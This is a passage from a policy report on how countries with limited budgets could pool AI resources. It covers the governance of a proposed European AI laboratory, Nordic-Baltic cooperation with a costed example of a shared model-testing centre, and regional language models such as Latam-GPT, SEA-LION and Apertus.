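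**Ownership of results.** CERN's convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, and in 1993 it released the World Wide Web software to the public for free. EFAI's founders also want open science, but they expect researchers to start companies. They have not said under which licences the laboratory will release its findings, models or model parameters.

These aims can conflict. Suppose the laboratory found a way to train models with half the compute. If it published the method at once, developers in the United States and China could use it on far more processors than any European company has. If it licensed the method only to companies in member states, universities elsewhere would get nothing from a project that was supposed to be open, and some scientists might not want to work there. As a compromise, the laboratory could publish papers promptly and give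 new European companies temporary priority on software or patents. Parameters need a stricter rule, because nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

The companies own no part of the laboratory in the announced structure, because the public consortium is the shareholder. Even if the statutes let companies join the consortium, EU law reserves a majority of the votes for member states, however much the companies pay. But a company can have influence without a vote. AMD already supplies the processors for LUMI-AI, a €387.8 million European public supercomputer due to start in 2027, and for a large French machine, according to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*. If AMD's engineers help the laboratory write software, it will probably run best on AMD's chips, and governments may then find it easier to buy more of them.

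This bargain may be reasonable, because AMD's larger rival Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and Europe could benefit from a second supplier that works well. The agreement could require the laboratory to choose its hardware through open competition, keep partners' staff out of those decisions, and deny partners any power to delay publication. It should also fix the companies' payments in advance, because a partner that decides each year whether to pay can threaten to stop.

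**Exit.** CERN members can leave after giving notice. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave to save about €20 million a year, but the chancellor overruled the decision within days. Richer countries joining COVAX could pay $1.60 per dose upfront and commit to buying, or pay $3.10 upfront and keep the right to refuse particular vaccines.

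A member's departure could do more damage to EFAI than to CERN, because EFAI's computers stand on members' own territory. CERN kept its accelerators when Spain left, but EFAI would lose more than a third of its computing hours under the uncapped formula if Germany left. The agreement could require two years' notice, let running experiments finish, and specify whether a former member keeps the right to use earlier results.

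Companies also need exit terms, including for when they are forced to leave. At the Paris summit Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News. AMD must follow American export rules. If the US government stopped it from delivering processors or sending engineers, a promise of computing time would be worth little, so the founders should agree now whether AMD would owe cash instead.

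## What can small neighbouring countries pool?

Finland is the only Nordic or Baltic country among EFAI's founders. The other seven (Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden) have to prepare for the same frontier models with much smaller budgets than Germany's or France's, and Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people. But together, the eight countries have about 34 million inhabitants, and their combined economy would be the fifth largest in Europe, according to Mikael Ljungblom of AI Sweden, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Big tech backers put Nordic AI bid into perspective*.

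The Nordic countries have a mixed record of pooling. In *Statsministerens tale til det danske stasjonssjefsmøtet*, a speech to Danish heads of mission, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that Nordic politicians after 1945 had hoped for regional answers on defence, currency and trade. "It all failed," he said, because Europe or the Atlantic alliance provided those things on a larger scale. The Nordic countries did better with culture, a shared labour market and passport-free travel, which they had by the 1950s. This pattern suggests they are more likely to succeed at sharing testers or certificates than at building a Nordic frontier model.

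### New Nordics AI

The region's main joint body is New Nordics AI, a centre that helps companies and public services adopt AI. A group of Nordic experts on AI ethics proposed it in early 2024, according to Global Relay GRIP. That August, more than 100 leaders from government, business and universities met in Copenhagen to work out a common vision, which they published as *AI Vision for the Nordic region* (Nordic-Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness, 2025). The centre opened in Helsinki on 22 October 2025.

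The Nordic-Baltic AI centre's five founders are AI Sweden, AI Finland, Digital Dogme from Denmark, TEK Norge from Norway and Almannarómur, an Icelandic centre for language technology. None of them is a ministry, so they cannot change a law or commit a government to spending. The Nordic Council of Ministers, through which the Nordic governments cooperate, is giving DKK 30 million (about €4 million) over three years, according to Nordic Innovation's *New Nordic-Baltic AI center launched*.

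Google and Microsoft also donated. Computer Weekly found that they pledged their donations just before the launch and had the centre keep the amounts secret. Iida Lähdemäki, one of the centre's interim leaders, said only that the donations were significant but smaller than the governments' grant.

Datacenter Forum's *Nordic-Baltic center 'New Nordics AI' officially launched* (2025) lists the centre's first three projects: a network to help companies apply the EU's AI Act, an effort to coordinate work on large language models, and a project on AI and energy. The language work matters because developers train their models mostly on English and have little commercial reason to make them work well in Icelandic. A week after the launch, Nordic education ministers agreed to pay for a large Nordic-language model but did not name a sum. Lähdemäki, who works at the centre, was more cautious. "We are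 not trying to build a competitor for OpenAI," Lähdemäki told Computer Weekly, adding that the centre would mostly bring companies and public bodies together to build tools for particular industries.

Lähdemäki and the other interim leader, Gísli Ragnar Guðmundsson, described their progress in Global Relay GRIP's *Turning Nordic-Baltic AI collaboration into action*. They had mapped the region's AI start-ups and the funding available to them. AI Sweden was mapping uses of AI in health care, and the AI Act network had entered its second phase. They wanted to build a support hub for public bodies and companies during 2026. They did not report a finished language model. The Baltic countries, which Computer Weekly described as "unmoved" at the launch, were due to join through their national associations in autumn 2026.

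Guðmundsson gave an example of what such a centre is for. If Sweden's tax authority develops an AI tool that works, it may well work in Iceland too, because the two countries run their public services in similar ways. Somebody has to know the tool exists and introduce the two authorities, and a small office can do that.

### The November 2026 agreements

New Nordics AI held a high-level forum in Copenhagen on 6 November 2026. After eight round tables, the participants agreed on 17 recommendations and presented them to Nordic and Baltic ministers that afternoon. In its announcement, New Nordics AI's *Pohjoismaiden ja Baltian maiden yhteinen tekoälyfoorumi esittelee suosituksia tekoäly-yhteistyön tiivistämiseksi* (2026), the centre highlighted five:

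- make the region more resilient and reduce its critical dependencies
- spread AI tools that already work in health and social care, and what people have learned from them, across borders
- plan energy and digital infrastructure together
- align and clarify regulation to create a common Nordic-Baltic AI market
- agree on a common direction for AI in education.

The last one is welcome, since most plans for AGI neglect schools. The announcement gives no budget or deadline for any of the five, and testing frontier models is not among them. Karoliina Partanen, who runs AI Finland, said that the region had to move from discussions and recommendations to action.

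The ministers adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty the same day. They agreed that the region relies too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services and infrastructure, and they want to cooperate more on procuring cloud connectivity and protecting subsea cables, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, then announced that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's main priority when it chairs the ministers' digital cooperation in 2027. In September, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, called for AI to stay under human direction, oversight and control, and Norway will follow up on that call.

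Norway has a year as chair to turn this priority into something that continues after its term. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries are represented in the international network of AI institutes only through the EU, and Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU, are not represented at all. A joint testing team could fill this gap.

Norway has also found a partner in Britain. Six days after the Copenhagen meeting, Micaelsen and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They agreed to explore cooperation on compute, defence, research and AI governance. Britain's AI Security Institute and the Norwegian body AI Norway would share their methods for testing models and what they know about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems.

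Two countries can reach an agreement faster than eight, and Norway gains contact with one of the world's most experienced testing institutes. But the statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and the cooperation depends on "available resources". Norway would also depend on Britain's access to American models. When Britain's institute lost access to new ones in September 2026, a partner relying on its results would have had none for those models. The other seven countries gain nothing from the arrangement unless Norway is allowed to share what it learns.

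### How LUMI divides a supercomputer

LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, is the region's most successful example of pooling for AI. Its ten founding countries were Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland (Lappalainen, *LUMI for Business*). The Netherlands became the eleventh member (IT4Innovations, *The Netherlands joins the LUMI consortium*). The machine and several years of its operation cost a little over €200 million. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's supercomputing partnership, paid half, Finland paid about a quarter, and the other members paid the rest.

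Computing time on LUMI is divided according to who funded it. EuroHPC owns half and gives it to researchers across Europe after experts have reviewed their proposals. Up to a fifth of that half can go to companies. The consortium countries divide the other half according to what each contributed, and each allocates its share under its own rules, as LUMI's *Resource allocation* explains. Estonia can therefore give time to an Estonian project without Switzerland's approval. This probably explains much of the consortium's success, because the members had to agree only once on what each would pay and seldom need to agree on anything else.

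Six of the countries (Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland) are now paying for a successor, LUMI-AI. EuroHPC JU (2026) expects users to get access in 2027. CSC, the Finnish organisation that runs both machines, says in *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* that the €387.8 million machine should have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI.

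Norway's contribution to LUMI-AI is €20.4 million, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer*, out of more than €612 million for the machine and its support services. That is 3.3 per cent of the budget, and Norway gets just over 3 per cent of the machine. EuroHPC again pays half, but its money doesn't double Norway's percentage, because EuroHPC's half of the computing time is open to all of Europe. Norway is buying a small part of a computer that it could not sensibly have built for itself, and it has also kept a national machine, Olivia.

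Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland are not among the six countries paying for LUMI-AI. A consortium that forms again for each new machine lets countries leave every few years without disrupting the project, which avoids some of the exit problems that EFAI will face. Experience of working together also helps. Kimmo Koski, who runs CSC, described LUMI-AI as a continuation of the existing consortium's work, and The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* gives this record as part of the reason the six were willing to pay again.

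LUMI-AI has been slow to procure, however. EuroHPC chose Finland as the host in December 2024, invited bids in May 2025 and signed the contract in August 2026.

### The Baltic and Polish bid

Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania planned something much larger in 2025, a Baltic AI Gigafactory with about 30,000 AI processors. Then the EU changed the rules for its gigafactories. EuroHPC now wants four medium-sized sites and three large ones, and even a medium site must start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips and grow to at least 75,000, according to Spider's Web's *Polska wchodzi do gry o procesory AI. Stawką jest miliard euro* (2026). One newer chip can count as several H100s.

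Poland decided to compete for a medium site. Private companies would design, build and finance it, and governments would promise to buy its services for five years after each phase opens. Those promises should total about €200 million for the first phase and perhaps another €800 million for the second, with the EU paying half. Poland has pledged €100 million for 2028 to 2033, according to Forsal's *Polska stawia na AI. Rząd otwiera drogę do udziału w europejskiej Gigafabryce*. That covers the national half of the first phase. The second phase would need another €400 million from national governments, so Poland has good reason to look for partners.

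Lithuania joined the bid in July 2026. It will pay only if the consortium wins, and in return its public institutions would get access to the site's computing power (Lrytas, *Lietuva ir Lenkija kartu kuria Europos dirbtinio intelekto gigagamyklą*, 2026). Poland was also preparing an agreement with Czechia, according to Erkul Dayanç's *Poland joins EU initiative to build AI gigafactories* (2026).

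Estonia and Latvia now feature in a rival plan. In November 2026 Nokia, the telecom operator Telia and three other companies announced that they would bid for a gigafactory spread over Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a site in Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). Since the plan comes from companies, the Estonian site doesn't prove that Estonia's government has chosen it over Poland's plan, but two groups of neighbours are competing for the same EU money.

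Neither has won anything yet. EuroHPC expects to sign contracts in early 2027, and the sites should open in 2028. The EU's funding is also uncertain. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska ogłasza przetarg na gigafabryki AI. Polska wśród zainteresowanych*, the Commission can guarantee only €1 billion from its current budget for all seven sites and is counting on about €4 billion more from the next one, which governments are still negotiating.

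Poland is discussing mutual promises with other countries, under which each would buy services from the other's site. If Poland's bid failed and its partner's succeeded, Polish users would still get some computing time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could ask both consortia for similar terms.

### What a shared testing centre would cost

Pooling reduces what each country pays towards fixed costs, which are the same whether a testing centre serves one country or eight. As an invented example, suppose the eight Nordic and Baltic countries open one centre to test frontier models, at a cost of €40 million a year. Of this, €32 million covers fixed costs: 60 specialists, a secure building, software and compute for the standard tests. The other €8 million, €1 million per country, pays for tests that individual countries order, such as a check on a chatbot for Latvian clinics. A country that built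 the same centre alone would therefore pay €33 million a year.

The table compares that with two ways of sharing the cost. The last column uses each country's approximate 2025 GDP as a simple measure of national income.

| Country | GDP, billions of US dollars | Alone, € million a year | Equal shares | Shares by GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 660 | 33 | 5 | 12.1 |
| Norway | 515 | 33 | 5 | 9.5 |
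| Denmark | 460 | 33 | 5 | 8.4 |
| Finland | 315 | 33 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Lithuania | 95 | 33 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Latvia | 48 | 33 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Estonia | 47 | 33 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Iceland | 38 | 33 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 2,178 | 264 | 40 | 40 |

Eight separate centres would cost €224 million more than one, because the countries would pay the fixed €32 million eight times instead of once. In practice the saving would be smaller, because Iceland would go without a centre rather than spend €33 million a year on one, about €85 for each inhabitant. Through the pool, Iceland would get a set of tests it would not otherwise have, for €700,000.

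Equal shares are easy to explain but hard on the smallest members. As a share of GDP, the €5 million would be about 17 times as large for Iceland as for Sweden. Shares based on GDP would avoid this, but Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland would then pay 90 per cent of the bill. Sweden might object to paying 17 times as much as Iceland for the same test results, but its share of €12.1 million would be little more than a third of what it would pay alone. It could still be tempted to pay nothing and rely on Britain's published tests.

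Pooling also reduces idle time. If each country needed the secure laboratory for six weeks a year, a national one would stand empty for 46 weeks, while one shared by all eight would stand empty for only four. One test of a newly released model can also serve all eight countries. Sharing is harder in a crisis that hits every country in the same week. If attackers used AI against all eight health services at once, each country would want the specialists first, so the members should agree beforehand on the order in which they will get help.

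Needing fewer specialists may be the most important saving from pooling. Eight separate centres would need 480 of them and would compete to hire the same few people. A small national team may also lose its only expert on biological weapons if that person changes jobs.

Pooling saves much less on costs that grow with use. If every country ordered twice as many tests of its own, the total bill would rise by €8 million whether they shared one centre or ran eight. The same is true of everyday AI in public services. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes pays for every note, so buying jointly with seven neighbouring countries saves only any bulk discount the seller offers.

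The members could therefore split the fixed €32 million by GDP and charge each country for the tests it orders. Sweden would then pay €10.7 million and Iceland €1.6 million. Iceland would pay more than in the table, but no member could run up a large bill at the others' expense.

### Are the sums too small?

Computer Weekly's main criticism of New Nordics AI is that the governments' contribution looks trivial beside the tens of billions of dollars Google and Microsoft have spent on AI infrastructure in the region. The contribution is indeed small, at DKK 30 million over three years. That is about one four-thousandth of $20 billion, or roughly 14 euro cents per Nordic inhabitant. Karen Ellemann, the secretary general of the Nordic Council of Ministers, conceded that it was "not a huge amount, to be honest".

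A coordinating office, though, needs far fewer resources than a data centre. To introduce the Swedish tax authority to the Icelandic one, it needs staff and a travel budget. The international Y2K centre could also stay small, because officials and engineers in each country did the actual work.

The criticism is valid for anything more ambitious. The grant is worth about €1.3 million a year, enough for perhaps ten staff. The hypothetical testing centre would cost 30 times as much, and a competitive language model would cost far more than that. If ministers expect New Nordics AI to produce a large model or prepare the region for AGI, the grant is too small.

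The region can afford to pool more, since Norway's €20.4 million payment for LUMI-AI is five times the whole grant to New Nordics AI. Ellemann said it had been hard to get governments to agree on the grant because it was unclear what the centre would do. Norway, by contrast, knew its payment would buy just over 3 per cent of LUMI-AI. Governments would probably be more willing to fund a joint testing centre if the proposal listed which models the centre would test, how soon each member would see the results, and what each would pay.

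I would worry more about the donors' influence than about the size of the grant.

The amounts are secret. Outsiders know only that the two companies gave less than the governments, so the companies' share could be almost half of the total. The centre's tasks include representing the region in EU policy debates, and Christine Sørensen of Google said at the launch that Google hoped to use the centre's political connections to reform AI regulation. Lähdemäki said that no funder could influence the centre's strategy or its work. In DataEthics.eu's *The Nordic and Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness*, Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the expert group that proposed the centre, had already asked for "an arm's length" from big technology companies.

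The conflict grew in November 2026, when the centre's forum recommended reducing critical dependencies. Google and Microsoft are two of the world's largest cloud providers, so they are helping to fund a centre that wants the region to depend less on companies like them. The centre could publish the amounts at no cost, which would let people judge the risk. A testing centre should be stricter and take no money from developers whose models it tests.

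### What to pool first

The eight countries should pool AI testers first, because most of the costs of testing are fixed, they all face the same frontier models, and none of them has enough specialists. A joint team could start with ten people inside an existing institute, borrow methods from Britain through Norway's agreement, and grow if developers gave it access to their models. That access is the main uncertainty, though a team representing 34 million people has a better chance of getting it than one representing only Estonia.

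Crisis planning comes second because it costs little. The neighbours also share some of the infrastructure that would fail in a crisis. In December 2024, damage to power and data cables between Finland and Estonia affected both countries. Earlier that year, the region's digital ministers had called for a joint approach to subsea cables, including better repair capabilities, in a declaration published by the Nordic Council of Ministers. The Nordic-Baltic Prime Ministers (2026) promised closer cooperation on resilience when they met in Tallinn in June. A joint exercise on an AI-assisted attack would fit this work and could take place within months.

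The third thing these countries can pool is regulatory work. Six of them must apply the EU's AI Act, and Norway and Iceland follow many EU rules through the European Economic Area. The act requires each EU country to offer a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision, and it lets several countries run one together. According to NeIC's *Joining forces in developing AI ecosystem* (2026), a study called the Nordic AI Union has examined how the region might run a shared sandbox, with a first workshop in Estonia in January 2026.

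Nordic and Baltic ministers agreed to develop a common way of certifying digital wallets, the phone apps that will hold Europeans' official identity documents, so that eight authorities would not repeat the same work. Computer Weekly reported that the project was on course to begin testing in April 2026. AI regulators can share sandboxes and guidance in the same way. Each country would still need its own officials to investigate complaints and impose fines, and that work grows with the number of companies using AI.

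Joint procurement could give the countries better contract terms, such as guaranteed service or a duty on the developer to alert them when something goes wrong. It ranks fourth because it is slow to arrange. Hospitals in different countries use different record systems, and their existing contracts end in different years. A small country can also sometimes bargain well alone, as Estonia did when it obtained a version of ChatGPT adapted for its schools. The ministers' plan to cooperate on cloud connectivity is a reasonable place to start because every government needs much the same thing.

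Compute has the best record of the six options, but it ranks fifth as a use for new money because LUMI-AI is already on its way, another machine would take years, and the cost rises with the number of processor-hours a country wants. The ranking would be different for Latvia and Lithuania, which belong to neither LUMI consortium. A small share of a large machine may be worth more to them than to Norway.

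Language data comes last because the languages differ so much. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are close enough for a model to learn from all three together, but Finnish and Estonian belong to another family, and Latvian text does little to improve a model's Icelandic. Iceland made progress largely by itself. Guðmundsson credits its language-technology work with making Icelandic the second language, after English, that OpenAI worked on for ChatGPT. The neighbours can still share software for cleaning text, model contracts with publishers, and tests that show where a model fails in a small language. New Nordics AI's language network could do this on its current budget, while each country pays to collect its own texts and recordings.

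## What can regions with little money share?

Latin American countries began with language data, which ranked last for the Nordic and Baltic countries. Most of the region speaks Spanish or Portuguese, so one collection of text is useful almost everywhere. Few of these countries have much computing power to share. The region's 2026 AI index covers 17,330 GPUs, according to La Tercera's *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA*. Brazil has 87.7 per cent of them and Chile has 2.1 per cent, or about 360. Five comparison countries, including Estonia and Singapore, average 29 times as many GPUs per inhabitant as Latin America.

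Research grants also buy less where there is no local infrastructure. In Agência Brasil's *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA* (2026), Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira of the Federal University of ABC estimated that half of an AI grant of 10 million reais would go on cloud storage from companies such as Amazon or Huawei.

### Latam-GPT

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched Latam-GPT, an open-weight model for Latin America and the Caribbean, in February 2026. Its engineers started with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta, trained it further on regional text, and then fine-tuned it on examples of instructions and good answers. The regional text comes from 20 countries and totals about 297 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), according to the model card on Hugging Face.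 Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists court decisions from Buenos Aires, Peruvian library records and Colombian school textbooks among the material.

Reports differ on how many partners took part in Latam-GPT. WTOP News' *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America* (2026) counts more than 30 institutions in eight countries, La Tercera's *LatamGPT* counts 60 in 15 countries, and the model card lists more than 75 institutions. The figures may cover different kinds of contribution. El Español's *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (2026) names Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Uruguay, Ecuador, Panama and Costa Rica among the countries that joined Chile.

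Far fewer partners provided cash. CENIA allocated about $300,000 and CAF, the region's development bank, another $250,000, according to *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026). These sums understate the full cost, because partners also gave text and Amazon helped with the computing. An Amazon manager quoted in La Opinión's *Lanzan Latam-GPT* (2026) said the company had cut the training time from 25 days to nine. The University of Tarapacá in northern Chile is meant to host later training on a new supercomputer that costs many times the model's own budget, close to $5 million according to Euronews (2026) or $10 million according to Rivero.

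CENIA released LatamGPT's weights in June 2026 without test results. An independent researcher then compared the model with three other open-weight models in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*.

| Test in Spanish, score out of 100 | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional culture (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Regional culture (Trueque) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
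| Academic knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT scored about two points higher than Llama on each cultural test and almost 16 points lower on academic questions. The most likely explanation is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material, but the researcher could not confirm this without the version from before fine-tuning. The win on CHOCLO is weaker evidence than it looks because CENIA's own project created that test, partly by machine, so its questions may resemble the training data. On Trueque, a test of 500 questions reviewed by people, Google's much smaller Gemma scored well above Latam-GPT. None of the four models is a frontier model, so the gap between Latam-GPT and the best systems is larger than the table shows.

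CENIA acknowledged at the launch that the model was weaker at complex reasoning. It is also hard to run because the weights alone need about 140 gigabytes of processor memory. About a month after the release, Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page showed 891 downloads. That count excludes people who use the model through someone else's server, but it is low for a project meant to serve a whole region.

Brazil and Chile have agreed to train the second version together, combining their computing power and technical teams. This would make better use of Brazil's processors, and the agreement suggests the project can survive the departure of Gabriel Boric, the Chilean president who launched it. As a reason for caution, Rivero points out that South American governments announced a shared fibre-optic network in 2009 to reduce their reliance on American routes, but never built it.

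### SEA-LION

Southeast Asia has a similar family of models, but one rich state, Singapore, pays for it. AI Singapore, a national research programme, launched SEA-LION in November 2023 and has released more than a trillion tokens of regional text, according to its *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions*. Singapore committed S$70 million (about US$52 million) to the wider language-model programme in 2023, nearly a hundred times Latam-GPT's cash budget. Its neighbours can use the results free, without negotiating shares of the cost, but have no vote on which languages are added next.

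*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes an adaptation of Nemotron 3, an open-weight model family from Nvidia. The larger model has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. Its average score across seven Southeast Asian languages was 63.4, up from 49.3 for the original Nemotron. Scores rose most in the weakest languages, from 5.0 to 31.4 in Burmese and from 21.8 to 56.4 in Tamil. The developers compared the model only with Nvidia's, so their results don't show whether it beats a frontier model in Burmese.

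Extra text could not fix the model's tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. The developers kept Nemotron's, which cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many pieces as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser did. The model can therefore process less Khmer text at once, and at a higher cost. The further training also included no dedicated Filipino text, so any improvement in Filipino at that stage came indirectly from other languages.

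The processor counts and training times reported for both sizes of the model imply about 13,000 GPU-hours, which would cost only about €26,000 at an assumed €2 an hour. This excludes failed experiments, earlier work on data and the salaries of about 40 contributors. Poor regions that want to adapt a model should therefore expect to spend much more on people and text than on processors.

### Apertus and its donated compute

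Adapting someone else's model is cheap because another organisation has paid for the original training. Switzerland paid to train its own model, Apertus, which two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. They trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, about 40 per cent of it not in English. The work took around 6 million GPU-hours, roughly 450 times as many as SEA-LION's latest adaptation.

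Few ministries or schools can run a model with 70 billion parameters, even if the download is free. When the Swiss model Apertus came out in September 2025, a non-profit service called Public AI offered it through an ordinary website. Amazon, the cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo Compute, AI Singapore, and the Swiss and Australian national computing centres contributed the processors. A user in Kenya could then try Apertus on a computer in another country without paying any of these organisations.

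Shared hosting like this suits poor countries because users in different time zones could keep the same processors busy. But free hosting lasts only as long as donors want to provide it, so a hospital should not depend on it without a paid contract or a second supplier.

### Africa's pledges and purchases

African governments have announced far more money for AI than they have secured. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawing on public, private and charitable capital. The $60 billion is a fundraising target, because their declaration did not commit any signatory to pay. That November, the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, which is firmer because the payer is named but is still a pledge rather than spending.

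The largest plan for shared computing came from Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. It said in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa, followed by 12,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, at a cost of up to $720 million. African researchers would rent time on them. A survey for the UN Development Programme found that only about 5 per cent of Africa's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed.

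The amount of electricity processors need is a good reason to put them in a few places. Running and cooling 3,000 of them would take roughly 4 megawatts day and night. A country with frequent power cuts would have to buy generators and fuel as well as the chips, whereas its researchers could use processors abroad from a laptop with a reliable internet connection. Governments could pool money to buy computing time in bulk and give it to universities, without owning a data centre.

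African Next Voices is much smaller, but with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, its researchers recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. That is around $240 an hour, and developers can use the recordings to train many different models.

### Help for the smallest states

A regional model is of limited use to a country whose digital ministry has three or four staff. Singapore and Rwanda published the AI Playbook for Small States in September 2024 through the Forum of Small States, a group of more than 100 UN members. It collects small countries' experience of writing AI policies, training people and using AI in public services. An official in Samoa can copy a procedure that worked elsewhere, but the playbook doesn't provide the money or staff to carry it out.

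The Commonwealth offers training and advice on national strategies through an AI consortium of governments, companies and universities. Thirty-three of the Commonwealth's 56 members are small states. In the Caribbean, UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, helped produce a regional AI policy roadmap in 2021, which gives governments common principles but no joint budget. The World Bank's AI accelerator for Latin America and the Caribbean lets public authorities from several countries sponsor one proposal together, according to the bank's *LAC AI Accelerator*. Each authority must sign a letter of commitment.

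Small islands have pooled resources more ambitiously in other fields. Countries in the eastern Caribbean have bought medicines together since the 1980s, and a survey in the early 2000s found prices about a third lower than the countries would have paid separately. Twelve Pacific countries jointly own the University of the South Pacific. Either group could use its existing organisation to buy AI services or employ a few shared specialists, which would be faster than founding a new one for AI.

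### Do regional models waste money?

Critics argue that frontier models already handle local languages, so regional models duplicate work that much richer companies do better. The evidence for Spanish and Portuguese largely supports them. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture, based on Wikipedia articles. Mistral's large general model answered 85 per cent correctly in Spanish. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored 82 per cent, about the same as mid-sized general models. Models are commonly trained on Wikipedia, so these scores probably overstate what all of them know, but they offer little reason to fund a regional model.

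An AI system that writes good Spanish may still give poor local information. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) tested three search engines and four AI systems on about 1,900 news events. The AI systems generally returned less varied news sources, and they showed less domestic news to local users who searched in their own language. Better retrieval might fix this more cheaply than a new model would.

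Supporters of Latam-GPT have a stronger case if they defend its data instead of the model. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an earlier article on the same tests, argues that newer models will overtake Latam-GPT within months, but any developer can keep using the text and the test questions. A model can also look up the text when it answers, without further training. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes a shared website for Latin American tests, sorted by task, subject and language variety, because Chilean Spanish differs from Colombian Spanish. A health ministry could use the website to choose between commercial models.

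Regional models make the most sense where companies have the least reason to invest. Latam-GPT's second version will include Quechua and either Nheengatu or Bororo, two Indigenous languages of Brazil, according to Exame's *Nheengatu ou Bororo* (2026). Even in such cases, governments should first collect text and recordings, then test the best existing models, and pay for training only if those models fail.

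### Does donated compute only change the supplier?

Sceptics can point to Latam-GPT. Amazon provided the cloud for its first version, and the model was still running there in August 2026. Microsoft has since given $250,000 in cloud credits, usable until February 2027, which now keep the model running, as CNN Chile's *Microsoft se suma a Latam GPT* reports. The base model still comes from Meta, under Meta's licence. Eugenio Herrera-Berg, an engineer at CENIA, acknowledged the contradiction in NPLA's *Lohnt sich der Traum von einer lateinamerikanischen KI?* (2026) and said the team wanted to do without Amazon's cloud in later versions.

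But it helps to be able to change supplier. A country that rents a closed model loses it when the developer withdraws service. If Microsoft's credits run out, CENIA can run the same weights on another computer. SEA-LION's developers have also changed the base model. *OpenSeal* (2026) records that earlier versions used Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and the developers later moved to Nemotron. They could do this because they had kept their own data and tests.

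An emergency replacement would also cost little. Renting four processors all year at €2 an hour each would cost about €70,000, or less than €5,000 for each of Latam-GPT's 15 countries. They could serve only a limited number of users, but would keep essential services going while the partners looked for a new host. Training the next version is harder to protect because it needs many more processors at once.

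Larger countries can spread their risk by working with rival powers. Brazil has divided its AI supercomputer projects between China and the United States, according to La República's *Brasil crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026). It has also signed the founding document of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. Chile's new government signed a partnership with OpenAI in November 2026 to train civil servants and support start-ups, with backing from a US export programme. The terms are unpublished, and opposition politicians have asked to see them, according to Gestión's *Chile y OpenAI firman acuerdo para la adopción de IA*. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell how easily Chile could leave the partnership.

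### AGI or everyday AI?

Nearly all of this work is about adopting ordinary AI. Latam-GPT, SEA-LION and Apertus are meant to make today's tools work in more languages, and the playbook helps ministries use those tools responsibly. None of these projects gives a government early access to frontier models, an emergency plan or money for displaced workers. If a foreign company cut off access to its models, an open-weight model could still translate letters, but it would be a poor substitute for a frontier model that can find flaws in a hospital's software.

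The teams are more useful for AGI preparation than the models they have built. They include people who can train and test language models, which most small countries lack. They can also check a model's safety in each language. After SEA-LION's adaptation, the larger model's score for recognising unsafe material rose from 0 to 66 in Tamil but fell from 55 to 49 in Indonesian. The teams could run such tests on every new frontier model they can access and share the results with the international network of AI institutes, which already includes Singapore and Kenya.

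## Could a group of middle powers build frontier AI?

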